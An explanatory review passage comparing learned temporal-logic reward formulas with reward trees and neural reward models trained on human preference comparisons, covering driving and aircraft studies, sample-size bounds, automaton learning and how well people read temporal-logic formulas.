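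The stop-sign result is practically a tie. With eight participants and 50 pairs, there are 400 cases, so the formula's lead of 0.3 points over the support vector machine is about one case, and its lead of 1.3 points over the Bradley-Terry model is about five. At the crossing, its leads of 2.7 and 3.0 points are 11 or 12 cases. The ten splits reuse each participant's 50 answers, so they are not independent experiments, and the published averages have no measure of spread. The crossing result slightly favours the formula, but another eight participants could plausibly change the order.

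The method used to fit the weights mattered more than the choice between the formula and its competitors. At the stop sign, the gradient method did 4.6 points worse on test pairs than random sampling with the same formula, even though the researchers reported only the gradient method's best run.

People's inconsistency also limits how well any method can predict their choices. Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and all the methods predicted test answers less well for participants who were less consistent.

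Karagulle and colleagues didn't compare their weighted formula with a deep network. Their Bradley-Terry model had a few weights on features they had chosen, whereas a neural reward model learns its own features from the states. A large network might have memorised 35 answers and predicted the other 15 badly, or it might have learned something about driving style that the frequency bands don't capture. Their result shows that a weighted formula can match simple statistical methods on small amounts of data from individual people.

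### The safety test

The formula won by a wide margin in another test in the same paper. For one participant at the stop sign, Karagulle and colleagues simulated rule-breaking trajectories and paired 100 of them with lawful ones. They trained each method on the participant's 50 original pairs and counted how often it ranked the lawful trajectory higher in the 100 new pairs. They then moved 50 of the new pairs into the training set and tested on the other 50.

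| Method | Lawful ranked higher, trained on lawful pairs only | Lawful ranked higher, violating examples added |
|---|---|---|
| WSTL, random sampling | 100% | 100% |
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 31% | 100% |

The formula was guaranteed to score 100% on this test, because a correct answer means ranking the trajectory that satisfies the formula above the one that violates it, and positive weights can never reverse that order. It would score 100% even with random positive weights and no training. Adding the violating examples to the training set raised its training accuracy from 92% to 96%, as expected if it still got 46 of the original 50 pairs right and all 50 new ones automatically.

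Without violating examples in their training data, both of the other methods did worse than chance, ranking the illegal trajectory higher in most pairs. The paper doesn't explain why. The participant may have liked some quality of lawful driving, such as a gentle approach, that cars which fail to stop show even more strongly. The training data contained no penalty for taking that quality too far.

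Fifty examples raised the support vector machine to 100% and the Bradley-Terry model to 87%. This may not hold for other pairs, and Karagulle and colleagues point out that the violating examples have to come from a simulator, which may not be realistic. Anyone who has the formula can instead check each trajectory against it, then use another method to rank the lawful ones. The WSTL score's advantage in this test therefore comes from the expert's rule, not from the weights learned from the participant's answers.

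### Twelve questions in a driving simulator

Participants found 50 pairs tiring, so the same group developed a version that chooses its questions as it goes. In the 2024 study *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues asked each person at most 12 training questions per situation.

The program starts with a random sample of weight settings, all equally probable. For each setting, it puts the weighted robustness of two trajectories into the Bradley-Terry formula to get the probability of each answer. After the person answers, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the settings that predicted the answer and lowers the probability of the rest. The program then asks about the pair whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the settings. It stops when one setting reaches a probability of 99% or the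 questions run out.

This method needs the overall scale of the scores, which the earlier WSTL objective did not use. The researchers set the scale by hand, enlarging the outermost weights until every setting gave its preferred answer a probability of at least 64%, even for the closest pair. When they tried a much more confident scale on artificial answers, the program fitted the answers to the questions it had asked almost perfectly but predicted the remaining answers poorly. After a few answers, it had ruled out every setting that was inconsistent with any of them and could not distinguish between the rest.

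Professional racing drivers recorded 17 trajectories for each of two situations, a pedestrian crossing and an overtaking manoeuvre. Eleven participants then compared replays in a driving simulator. After training, each participant answered three validation questions per situation, comparing the trajectory that the learned formula ranked highest with the lowest-ranked, the middle-ranked and a random one. The researchers discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

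The learned formulas agreed with 94% of training answers and 79% of validation answers, or about 50 of 63. In four cases, no setting reached the 99% threshold, and excluding these raises the validation figure to 86%. The questions were easier than random pairs would have been, because one of the three paired the formula's highest-ranked option with its lowest-ranked one. The 79% is therefore not comparable with the 77% and 91% from the earlier study.

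Part of the predictive power came from conditions unrelated to traffic law. For the crossing, the template also capped acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), but loosely enough that any reasonable driving would stay within the caps. Karagulle and colleagues added these conditions because each one adds weights, and more weights let the formula represent a wider range of preferences. A formula that states only the traffic rule may have too few weights to describe how someone likes to be driven.

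The study compared the method only with a version that asked randomly chosen questions, not with another kind of reward. In tests with artificial answers, the program needed a median of 10 questions in each situation to reach the 99% threshold when it chose them itself, and 25.5 and 24 when it drew them at random. In another test with artificial answers, the simulated person's true weights were missing from the sample. The learned formula then agreed with that person on 88% of all pairs at the crossing and 83% in overtaking, even though the template was exactly right.

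### Fitting the training pairs better doesn't always help

The Formula 1 experiment in the 2025 paper took its comparisons from finishing orders instead of people's choices. Karagulle and colleagues trained on the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza and predicted the order of every pair of cars in the 2025 race. Their formula combined five conditions, on starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car in front and laps completed. They compared two ways of fitting its weights, random sampling and the mixed-integer program.

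Excluding cars that did not start or finish, the mixed-integer program ordered 92.9% of the training pairs correctly, while random sampling averaged 86.7%. On the 2025 race, the program scored 81.7% and random sampling averaged 82.5%, so fitting the training data better did not improve its predictions. With those cars included, the program scored 85.3% on the 2025 race. Random sampling averaged 78.8%, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points.

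Accuracy depends heavily on which conditions the template includes. With all cars included, the formula without the lap-time condition fitted the training races better than the full formula, at 90.2% against 85.3%, but its accuracy fell to 64.7% on the 2025 race. A formula can overfit, as a network can, so a high score on the training comparisons doesn't show that it contains the right conditions.

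None of these studies compares a formula with a deep network. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that fits a temporal logic reward and a deep network to the same human comparisons.

### Reward trees against neural networks

The nearest direct test of a structured reward against a neural one comes from aircraft simulation. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learned rewards in the form of decision trees. A reward tree applies a series of threshold tests to each moment of a trajectory, such as whether the altitude is below 50. The results lead to an endpoint, called a leaf, with a fixed reward. A trajectory's score is the sum of these rewards over all its moments.

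The program builds the tree in four steps:

1. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a total score for each trajectory from the comparisons alone, without looking at what happened in it.
2. It gives each leaf an average of these scores, in which trajectories that spend more time in the leaf count for more.
3. It adds the threshold question that most reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs, and repeats this until no single question helps or the tree reaches a size limit.
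4. It removes questions that contribute too little to justify the extra size.

For the third step, the researchers also tried an older rule that chooses questions to make the trajectory scores within each leaf as similar as possible.

In the three tasks, a simulated jet had to join another aircraft in formation ("Follow"), stay above a safe altitude while chasing one that turned unpredictably ("Chase"), or approach a runway ("Land"). Engineers helped choose 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll angle, and both kinds of reward model received the same ones. The planning algorithm and the method of choosing pairs were also the same, so only the reward model differed. The neural model had three layers of 256 units, according to a later version of the study, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023).

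A program, not pilots, gave the answers by comparing trajectories using a hidden reward function that the researchers had written, and in the main experiments it never made a mistake. Each run used 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories, and the researchers repeated it ten times for each task and model.

They then measured how well the resulting policy flew according to the hidden reward. The table shows the median regret ratio, which is 0 if the policy did as well as one that used the hidden reward directly and 1 if it did no better than random actions. Negative values are possible because a learned reward is sometimes easier to optimise than the hidden one.

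| Task | Neural network | Tree, splits chosen by wrongly ordered pairs | Tree, older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The network did better than the trees in all three tasks, although the better trees, with about 20 leaves each, came close in Chase and Land. The difference was largest in Follow, where the hidden reward is a plain weighted sum of distance, closing speed and tilt. A tree's output changes in steps, so it can only approximate a smooth slope. The hidden rewards in the other two tasks have more terms and sudden jumps, such as a penalty of 100 for flying below the safe altitude, and a tree can represent a jump with a single split. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear. This remains a hypothesis, because there were only three tasks and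 they differ in other ways too.

In Follow and Land, the better trees ordered more of the collected pairs correctly than the networks did, even though the policies trained on the trees flew worse. This is partly because the tree-building procedure directly minimises the number of wrongly ordered pairs, while the network minimises cross-entropy. The pairs also differed somewhat between the two models, because each reward shaped the policy that produced the next trajectories. When Bewley and colleagues tested both models on the same separate set of trajectories, the networks ranked them slightly better in some tasks and no better in others.

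The better predictor of choices isn't always the better reward for training. A comparison between two trajectories only constrains their total rewards, but a planner also depends on how the reward changes from one moment to the next. A tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf. If the jet is far from its target and every available manoeuvre stays in the same leaf, moving closer doesn't increase the reward.

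Neither the trees' nor the network's performance dropped much when the comparisons were cut from 1,000 to 250, and neither clearly got worse until about 20% of the answers were wrong. On most measures, the network's lead over the trees shrank as the data became scarcer or less reliable. These tests used five runs per setting, and the wrong answers still followed the Bradley-Terry model, which real people's mistakes may not do.

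An earlier experiment gives reason for caution, because reward trees that worked with artificial answers did less well with human ones. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) first trained trees on artificial answers in four simple tasks, and the resulting policies came close to those trained on the true reward in every task. They then trained trees on answers from 62 people about the same recorded trajectories. These trees worked nearly as well for balancing a pendulum and landing a spacecraft, but failed in a maze and in driving a small car to a goal. In the maze, most recorded trajectories that got near the food had also reached it, so the tree rewarded the whole area. The policy learned most of the route but had no incentive to take the last steps.

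### What carries over to temporal logic

Each threshold test in a tree is a predicate, and the path to a leaf joins several of them with "and". The aircraft experiments therefore give some idea of how much performance a designer loses by building a reward from a few tests on named quantities. The loss in those tasks was moderate at most, but experts had helped choose the features. An STL formula depends just as much on having the right quantities to test.

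The results provide little evidence about the temporal part of temporal logic, because a reward tree looks at one moment at a time and can't express "visit A before B" unless someone adds a feature that records the past. It also adds up rewards, so other rewards can outweigh a broken rule. In Chase, the best tree learned the altitude limit of 50, and its policy broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The formula "always stay above 50" would have ranked each of those eight flights below every flight that kept to the limit, whatever the weights.

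Trees also learn their questions and thresholds from the comparisons, while a person writes a template's structure beforehand. A template can therefore include knowledge that trees have to learn, but also mistakes that a tree could have avoided.

The comparison also depends on the form of the hidden reward. In all three aircraft tasks, it was a sum over moments, which is what both the neural model and the tree assume. A formula built from minima would fit Follow poorly, because there a little less tilt can make up for a little more distance. Such a formula might do better with people who judge a flight by its worst moment. The earlier human results from Kim and colleagues suggest that a plain sum over moments doesn't describe people's judgements well.

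### Trees trained like networks

Building reward trees step by step doesn't work well for images, because a threshold on a single pixel makes a poor question. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) instead trained the whole tree by gradient descent, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as a neural reward model. Each question in the tree returns a probability of going left or right. The reward can be soft, an average over all leaves weighted by the probability of reaching them, or hard, the value of the most likely leaf. Only the hard reward lets a reader trace a score to a few yes-or-no decisions.

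They trained policies on both kinds of output and on neural rewards fitted to the same comparisons. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart, walking through grids where a handwritten digit shows each square's value, and playing two Atari games. A program generated the cart comparisons from the true reward, and the Atari comparisons came from a public set from earlier work. The Atari rows show results for the better of two ways of training the tree, averaged over the middle half of the results to reduce the influence of a few lucky runs.

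| Task and measure | Tree, soft | Tree, hard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, score out of 200 | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Grid with digits 0–3, % of the best possible score | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Grid with digits 0–9, % of the best possible score | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout, game score | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, game score | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

On the simple tasks, the tree did about as well as the network or better. The cart result is less clear than it looks, because the network's score varied widely across its ten runs, with a standard deviation of 59. The cart was supposed to stay on a stretch of track as well as keep the pole upright, but neither reward captured the track requirement. In the training data, the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted stretch, policies trained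 on the trees scored about 8 and those trained on the network about 21, compared with 172 for the true reward.

In the grids, the design of the leaves mattered more than the choice between a tree and a network. The trees in the table had leaves that could take any value within a range. When Kalra and Brown restricted each leaf to a fixed list of rewards, the trees reached only 72% and 80% of the best possible score.

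The network was clearly ahead in the Atari games, where the input is a stack of video frames. In Breakout, it scored 48.9 points in the middle half of the results, against 29.3 for one version of the tree. That tree had a higher plain average than the network, 83.5 against 58.3, only because of a few very high scores. Going by the middle half of the results, the best tree result in each game came from the soft output, which mixes all the leaves and so loses much of the readability that was the reason to use a tree. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard output gives the policy too little guidance, because the reward stays the same until the game crosses into another leaf.

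## Does a formula need fewer comparisons than a network?

A formula template leaves only its weights to learn, so it should need fewer comparisons than a network, but the case for this rests mostly on theory. In the driving study, Karagulle and colleagues fitted their formula to 35 answers per person, while Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human answers for each simulated robot task. This gap seems to fit the theory, but the tasks were different. In the aircraft study, reward trees and networks learned the same tasks, and neither got much worse with a quarter of the comparisons.

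### The guarantee for a small set of candidates

Suppose a program chooses a reward from a finite set H of |H| candidates. A candidate's error is the share of all pairs that it puts in the wrong order. Suppose also that one candidate agrees with every answer the person would give. The program collects m comparisons, drawn independently from the same source as the pairs it will face later, and picks a candidate that agrees with all of them.

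This fails if a bad candidate survives by luck. A candidate with an error above ε agrees with one random comparison with a probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is less than exp(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H| × exp(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

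The random search in the driving study drew 1,000 weight settings for each training set, so |H| is 1,000. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, and the bound is (6.91 + 3.00) / 0.1, or about 100 comparisons. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only about 69 comparisons. Halving the permitted error doubles the total.

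A perfect candidate is unlikely, since people contradict themselves and 1,000 random settings may all miss the right weights. The program then has to pick the candidate with the fewest wrong answers and hope that its observed error is close to its true error. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a bound for this case:

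m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

With the same numbers, this comes to about 530 comparisons, and the guarantee is weaker. Each candidate's observed error is within 10 percentage points of its true error, so the chosen candidate could be up to 20 points worse than the best one in the set. Getting within 10 points of the best requires an ε of 0.05, which raises the number of comparisons to about 2,120.

The driving study had far fewer answers, only 35. With 1,000 candidate formulas, Hoeffding's bound then allows a gap of 39 points between training and true accuracy. The formula's 81% training accuracy at the stop sign would guarantee only 42% on new pairs, which is worse than guessing. The actual drop on the test pairs was about four points. The bound is far too loose even for the formula, so it can't explain why 35 answers worked as well as they did.

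Both bounds also assume independent random pairs. The finishing order of a 20-car race contains 190 pairs, but they provide much less information than 190 independent answers, because if A beat B and B beat C, then A must have beaten C. Choosing which pairs to ask about also breaks the assumption, but it can reduce the number of comparisons needed. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, so ten ideal questions could single out one candidate in 1,024. The online version of the driving method came close to this ideal, needing a median of 10 questions when the answers were artificial.

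### Why the bounds say little about networks

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained small reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. There are 4,096 weights between those two layers alone. If each weight takes 32 bits, those weights have 2^131,072 possible settings, and the bound for a perfect candidate is more than 900,000 comparisons. Zhou and Biyik used 60 comparisons plus a small warm-up set.

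The bound gives a number of comparisons that is enough in the worst case, but far fewer may be enough in practice. It treats every setting of the weights as equally likely to come out of training. Training actually starts from one setting and moves in small steps, so it reaches only some of the others, and many settings produce nearly the same reward. Zhou and Biyik cite growing evidence that a task often needs far fewer parameters than the network has, so they adjust the network along only 200 directions instead of changing every weight separately. Even so, 200 numbers of 32 bits each would put the bound at about 44,000 comparisons.

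The same calculation gives a large bound for formulas. "Eventually reach the goal and always keep clear" has 102 weights over 50 time steps, which at 32 bits each gives a bound of about 22,700 comparisons. The figure of 100 comes from drawing only 1,000 candidates, not from using logic. Hoeffding's bound would still be 530 for 1,000 random networks. But hardly any of those networks would rank driving sensibly, while every one of the 1,000 formulas puts lawful driving first and measures quantities that matter to drivers. A small random sample of formulas is likely to contain a good candidate because an expert built the relevant knowledge into the template.

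A template can also be a large class. In their 2026 paper on rankings, Karagulle and colleagues call a template rank-realizable for a set of trajectories if every possible ranking of the set can be produced by some choice of weights. They define the template's rank-capacity as the size of the largest such set. They compare this to the VC dimension, learning theory's usual measure of how flexible an infinite class is, although results about the VC dimension don't carry over. The number of weights doesn't reliably indicate rank-capacity. Joining a formula to a copy of itself with "or" can make new rankings possible without changing the rule, while joining the two with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings.

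In a robot navigation task, a practical template could not produce every ranking of the experiment's trajectories, some of which were very similar. But its rank-capacity was larger than the number of trajectories in the experiment, which means the template can put some larger set of trajectories in any order. On such a set, learning that someone prefers A to B doesn't rule out either order of C and D, so the template by itself gives no reason to expect good predictions from a few answers.

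### What the template already contains

A fair count has to include the work of writing the template. For the pedestrian crossing, Karagulle and colleagues had to choose the signals (the car's position, its speed and whether a pedestrian is present), set the speed limit and the position of the crosswalk, and decide how to combine the conditions. The stop-sign formula also needed an artificial signal to prevent ties. They note that such formulas are common in driving, wherever a rule involves a full stop or a yes-or-no signal such as a traffic light, so similar repairs will be needed again. Shah and colleagues note that writing a formal specification often requires close knowledge of both the environment and the logic, which makes it hard for non-experts.

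Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 study took three to five seconds per comparison, or 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. In the eight hours an expert might spend writing and testing a template, a contractor could make 5,760 to 9,600 comparisons, more than people gave for any Atari game in that study. An hour of the expert's time probably also costs more, so for a single user the network could easily be cheaper.

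One template can serve many users. In the driving study, one formula per situation served all eight participants, and only the weights differed. If a template took eight hours to write and saved each user half an hour of answering questions, the time saved would equal the writing time after 16 users, and a carmaker has many more than that. A template may also remain useful after a particular machine is replaced. In their 2025 paper, Karagulle and colleagues want the learned score to express what people want independently of any specific agent or environment, and Shah and colleagues list easy transfer between environments among the benefits of formal specifications.

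This reply is convincing for traffic law, which everyone shares and which changes slowly. It is weaker for a task like the backflip, which relied on human judgments because nobody could easily write down a reward. Reuse is also limited within driving, since the stop-sign formula doesn't help at a pedestrian crossing, and networks can reuse knowledge too.

### How many comparisons networks have used

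The table lists the number of comparisons for neural reward models and, in the last row, for the driving formula. The 2017 rows come from Christiano and colleagues, the 2023 row from Kim and colleagues, and the 2026 row from Zhou and Biyik. The 2025 rows come from *Residual Reward Models*, whose method builds the reward model on prior knowledge, such as a reward learned from demonstrations.

| Year | Task | Comparisons per task | What else the program received |
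|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 | – |
| 2017 | Seven Atari games | 5,500 | – |
| 2017 | Backflip | 900 | – |
| 2023 | Mazes, walking and hopping, robot arm | 100–1,000 | existing recordings |
| 2025 | Walking robots | 500–1,000 | a reward from prior knowledge |
| 2025 | Pressing a button, opening or unlocking a door, sweeping an object | 5,000–10,000 | a reward from prior knowledge |
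| 2026 | Twelve simulated control tasks | 60 | existing recordings, a warm-up set |
| 2024 | Driving formula, per person and situation | 35 | a template |

The number of comparisons used depends on the task, the source of the trajectories and the knowledge supplied beforehand. It has not fallen steadily over time, and some work still used ten thousand comparisons in 2025.

The unit being compared also changes from row to row. Christiano and colleagues used short clips. They found that longer clips gave the network more information per clip but less per frame, and that beyond a certain length, the time to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had asked about whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. Kim and colleagues needed at most ten minutes for most of their tasks,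 and one to two hours for the longest.

Participants in the driving study compared pairs of clips, each showing a car's whole approach to a stop sign or crossing. Karagulle and colleagues report that even fifty such pairs "could be overwhelming" and consider hundreds at one sitting impractical. The gap between 35 and 700 therefore overstates the difference in effort, and one person is unlikely to supply even the 100 comparisons that the most favourable bound requires.

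The usefulness of an answer also depends on who gives it. In the 2017 robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as artificial ones to equally useful, and in one task they were clearly better. In most of the Atari games, human answers were about as good as the same number of artificial ones or slightly worse, and often matched 40% fewer artificial ones.

The 60 comparisons of Zhou and Biyik were artificial in the main experiments. Their method chooses each question using what it has learned so far:

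1. It trains the network briefly on the warm-up set and records how the weights change. From these changes it extracts the 200 directions along which it will adjust the network.
2. It keeps a probability distribution over positions along those directions. After each answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements.
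3. It draws 100 networks from this distribution and asks about the pair whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty. These are typically pairs on which the sampled networks make confident but conflicting predictions.

Policies trained on the resulting rewards did as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. The same was true of policies from the four rival methods for choosing questions, including a set of five separately trained networks, so the low number of comparisons doesn't depend on this one method. The method also worked with 200 randomly chosen directions and no initial data, so the warm-up set isn't essential.

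The policies, however, learned from existing recordings, some of expert-level behaviour, so part of their success may be due to the recordings. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted the answers well. They attribute this to disagreement between the workers, since their method assumes a single person with one set of preferences.

Pretrained models can replace some of the human answers. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model already trained to relate images to text. The model compares the clips, and only pairs on which its predictions are very uncertain go to a more reliable source, whose answers are then used to fine-tune the model. In several robot-arm tasks, this matched or beat earlier methods with up to 80% fewer questions to the reliable source.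 Reusing the fine-tuned model on other tasks raised the total reduction to as much as 90%. Like a template, such a model adds knowledge that the count of answers leaves out, and the work of training it is spread over many uses. Unlike with a template, nobody has to write down the rule for the new task.

Prior knowledge doesn't always help. *Residual Reward Models* includes a test in which a network first learned a reward from demonstrations and then continued training on comparisons. The network ended up performing far worse than the residual model built on the same demonstrations. When training switched to comparisons, the gradient fell to nearly zero and the network almost stopped learning.

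### Learning the structure as well

If the program also has to find the rule, the expert has less to write but the teacher has more to do. REMAP, an algorithm by Hsiung and colleagues, learns an automaton from comparisons. They prove that the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to mn² × ln(mn²), where n is the number of states in the automaton and m is the length of the longest sequence with which the teacher corrects a wrong automaton. This limit is polynomial, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by a little more than four.

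The logarithm arises because REMAP uses comparisons to sort all the event sequences in its table. In experiments on 14 tasks in two simple grid worlds, it needed about 0.21 × N × ln N comparisons for N sequences, or roughly 1,460 for a table of 1,000. The classic algorithm L*, which asks for the value of each sequence directly, would need exactly 1,000 values.

Comparisons are not enough for REMAP, however. It also needs equivalence queries, in which the teacher checks a complete automaton and, if it is wrong, supplies a counterexample with its correct value. The maximum number of these is n plus the number of possible output values minus one, so an automaton with four states and three values needs at most six. As an alternative, Hsiung and colleagues let the teacher test the automaton on random sequences. The required sample for the k-th check closely resembles the bound for a perfect candidate:

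(ln(1/δ) + k × ln 2) / ε

For 10% error and 95% confidence, the first check takes 37 sequences and the tenth takes 100. This version also tends to need many more comparisons, because sampling adds sequences to the table.

Both versions require a consistent teacher. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of values fits the answers, and Hsiung and colleagues leave such inconsistency to future work. Their teachers were programs, and people are less consistent, as the repeated stop-sign questions showed. Someone must still define the events that the automaton reads, such as "the robot is at the desk", so part of the hidden work behind the template remains.

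Shah and colleagues demand less of the teacher by mixing comparisons with membership queries, which ask whether a single trajectory is acceptable. Their program assigns a penalty to each kind of question and chooses the next one by weighing its penalty against the number of candidate rules it should eliminate. In one experiment, a simulated robot started with the rules that it must avoid lava and reach a charging tile, and had to learn that after stepping in water it must dry off before charging. L* needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries to learn this rule. When Shah and colleagues set the penalty for a membership query at four times that for a comparison, their program used fewer than 11 membership queries but asked more questions overall.

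On average, the method needed about two extra comparisons for each membership query it avoided. That trade is worthwhile only if a comparison takes less than half the effort of a yes-or-no judgement, or if people answer comparisons much more reliably. The teacher was again a program, so the experiment doesn't show whether either is true of people. Unlike REMAP, the method can detect contradictory answers and set them aside, as long as there are not too many.

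## Can people read and check the learned reward?

Writing a template takes an expert's time, and one expected benefit is a reward that people can read. Karagulle and colleagues (2025) present this as an advantage over neural networks, because each learned weight shows how important its part of the formula is. Some readers may want to know what the reward measures, such as whether clearance counts at all. Others may want to predict how a robot that maximises it will behave, or want proof of a property, for instance that a trajectory that hits a pedestrian never outscores one that doesn't. A short formula makes it easy to see what the reward measures, but predicting the behaviour has proved much harder, and software does most of the proofs.

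### Do the weights show what matters?

A predicate's margin at a given moment is multiplied by the product of the weights in every layer above it. Karagulle and colleagues call this product the base weight in their 2026 paper. Suppose one formula has an outer weight of 3 on clearance and a weight of 1 on every moment, and another has an outer weight of 1 on clearance and a weight of 3 on every moment. Both multiply every clearance margin by 3, so the two formulas always give a trajectory the same score. Someone who compared only the outer weights would wrongly conclude that clearance matters three times as much in the first formula.

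Different base weights can also produce the same ranking. The 2026 paper uses four trajectories, each a single moment long, and the formula "x is at least 0 and y is at least 0". The table shows the trajectories' scores when the weight on x is 1 and the weight on y varies.

| Trajectory | x margin | y margin | Score, y weight 1.1 | Score, y weight 3.9 | Score, y weight 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
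| A | 8 | 0.125 | 0.138 | 0.488 | 0.513 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.550 | 1.950 | 2.000 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| D | 0.125 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Any y weight between 1 and 4 gives the order B, C, A, D, so comparisons of these four trajectories can't distinguish 1.1 from 3.9. If the weight is read as importance, 1.1 would mean that x and y matter about equally, and 3.9 that y matters almost four times as much. Comparisons of other trajectories could narrow the range, but readers can't tell from a single learned number how wide the range still is.

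A weight also has no effect unless its term determines the minimum or maximum. In the earlier example, P has a goal margin of 0.5 and a clearance margin of 2, while Q has margins of 1.5 and 0.4. With a goal weight of 1, P's score is 0.5 for every clearance weight above 0.25, and Q's is 1.5 for every clearance weight above 3.75. At a clearance weight of 10, the goal margin therefore determines both scores, even though clearance looks far more important from the weights.

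Some weights can't affect a particular trajectory's score. The 2025 paper gives the formula "eventually, between times 3 and 5, the signal is between 0 and 5" and a signal with the values −1, 4 and 2 at those times. The margins are −1, 1 and 2. No positive weight can make the first margin the largest, so the weight at time 3 has no effect on the score. The weight at time 4 matters only if it is more than twice the weight at time 5. If a weight never affects the score of any training trajectory, people's answers contain no information about it. Its value then comes from the random draw or, in the Formula 1 experiment, from a penalty on large weights.

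The size of a weight also depends on the units. If someone records clearance in centimetres, Q's margin of 0.4 becomes 40, and the clearance weight must drop from 3 to 0.03 to keep the scores the same, which makes it smaller than the goal weight of 1. For the Formula 1 data, Karagulle and colleagues rescaled every signal to run from 0 to 1, which removes the units but makes the weights depend on the range of the data. If lap times span 20 seconds, a margin of 10 seconds becomes 0.5. If one very slow lap stretches the span to 100 seconds, the same margin becomes 0.1 and needs a weight five times as large to have the same effect. The order of importance in that study also changed when the researchers included cars that had not started or finished.

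Formulas are much better at explaining a single score. A reader can follow the minima and maxima to the predicate and moment that determined it. With weights of 1 and 3, Q scores 1.2 because its clearance at the tightest moment was 0.4 metres. At 0.45 metres it would have scored 1.35, which anyone can check by hand. To see which conditions matter overall, one could count how often each determines the score across many trajectories. That count depends on which trajectories one includes, but it doesn't change with the units as long as one adjusts the weights to match.

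### How well people read formulas

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic readable, none of which had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. They then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. In each of 30 cases, participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL formula that restricted the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan allowed by the formula would win, some allowed plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula.

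Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but always answering "valid" would score about 50%, because half of the formulas were valid, meaning that every allowed plan won. People tended to accept formulas whether or not they were valid, and when a formula allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Accepting invalid formulas is a serious problem in safety checks, whose purpose is to find the exceptions.

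Showing formulas as indented English text or as decision trees did not significantly improve participants' accuracy, so symbols were not the main obstacle. Participants did prefer the English. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with a similar game, tested whether working through examples helps. Fifty-five people each judged ten formulas as valid or invalid. A control group simply answered, while two other groups had to draw three winning trajectories before calling a formula valid, or one losing trajectory before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, software also checked that the drawn trajectories obeyed the formula. The control group was right 62% of the time, the group that drew without checks 66%, and the group with checks 67%.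 The differences were not statistically significant, and guessing would give 50%. The overall average of 65% isn't comparable with the earlier 45%, because people chose between two answers instead of three and the formulas were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols.

Some of the difficulty comes from the temporal operators themselves. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL in which every basic statement is either true or false at each step. Two groups of students and a group of researchers who had used LTL before translated formulas into English and English into formulas. A later paper, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), put similar questions to 24 people at or connected with a research symposium on the version of LTL for sequences that end,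 as recorded trajectories do. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23 | 47 |
| 11 students, interviewed | 24 | 47 |
| 29 researchers | 15 | 28 |
| 24 symposium respondents | 20 | 34 |

About half of the larger student group and nine of the 11 interviewed students wrongly thought that "A until B" holds even if B never happens. On that reading, a car that waits forever at a crossing that never clears would satisfy "stay stopped until the crossing is clear", but in temporal logic it violates the rule. When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out an "always", so that a rule meant for the whole trajectory applied only at one moment.

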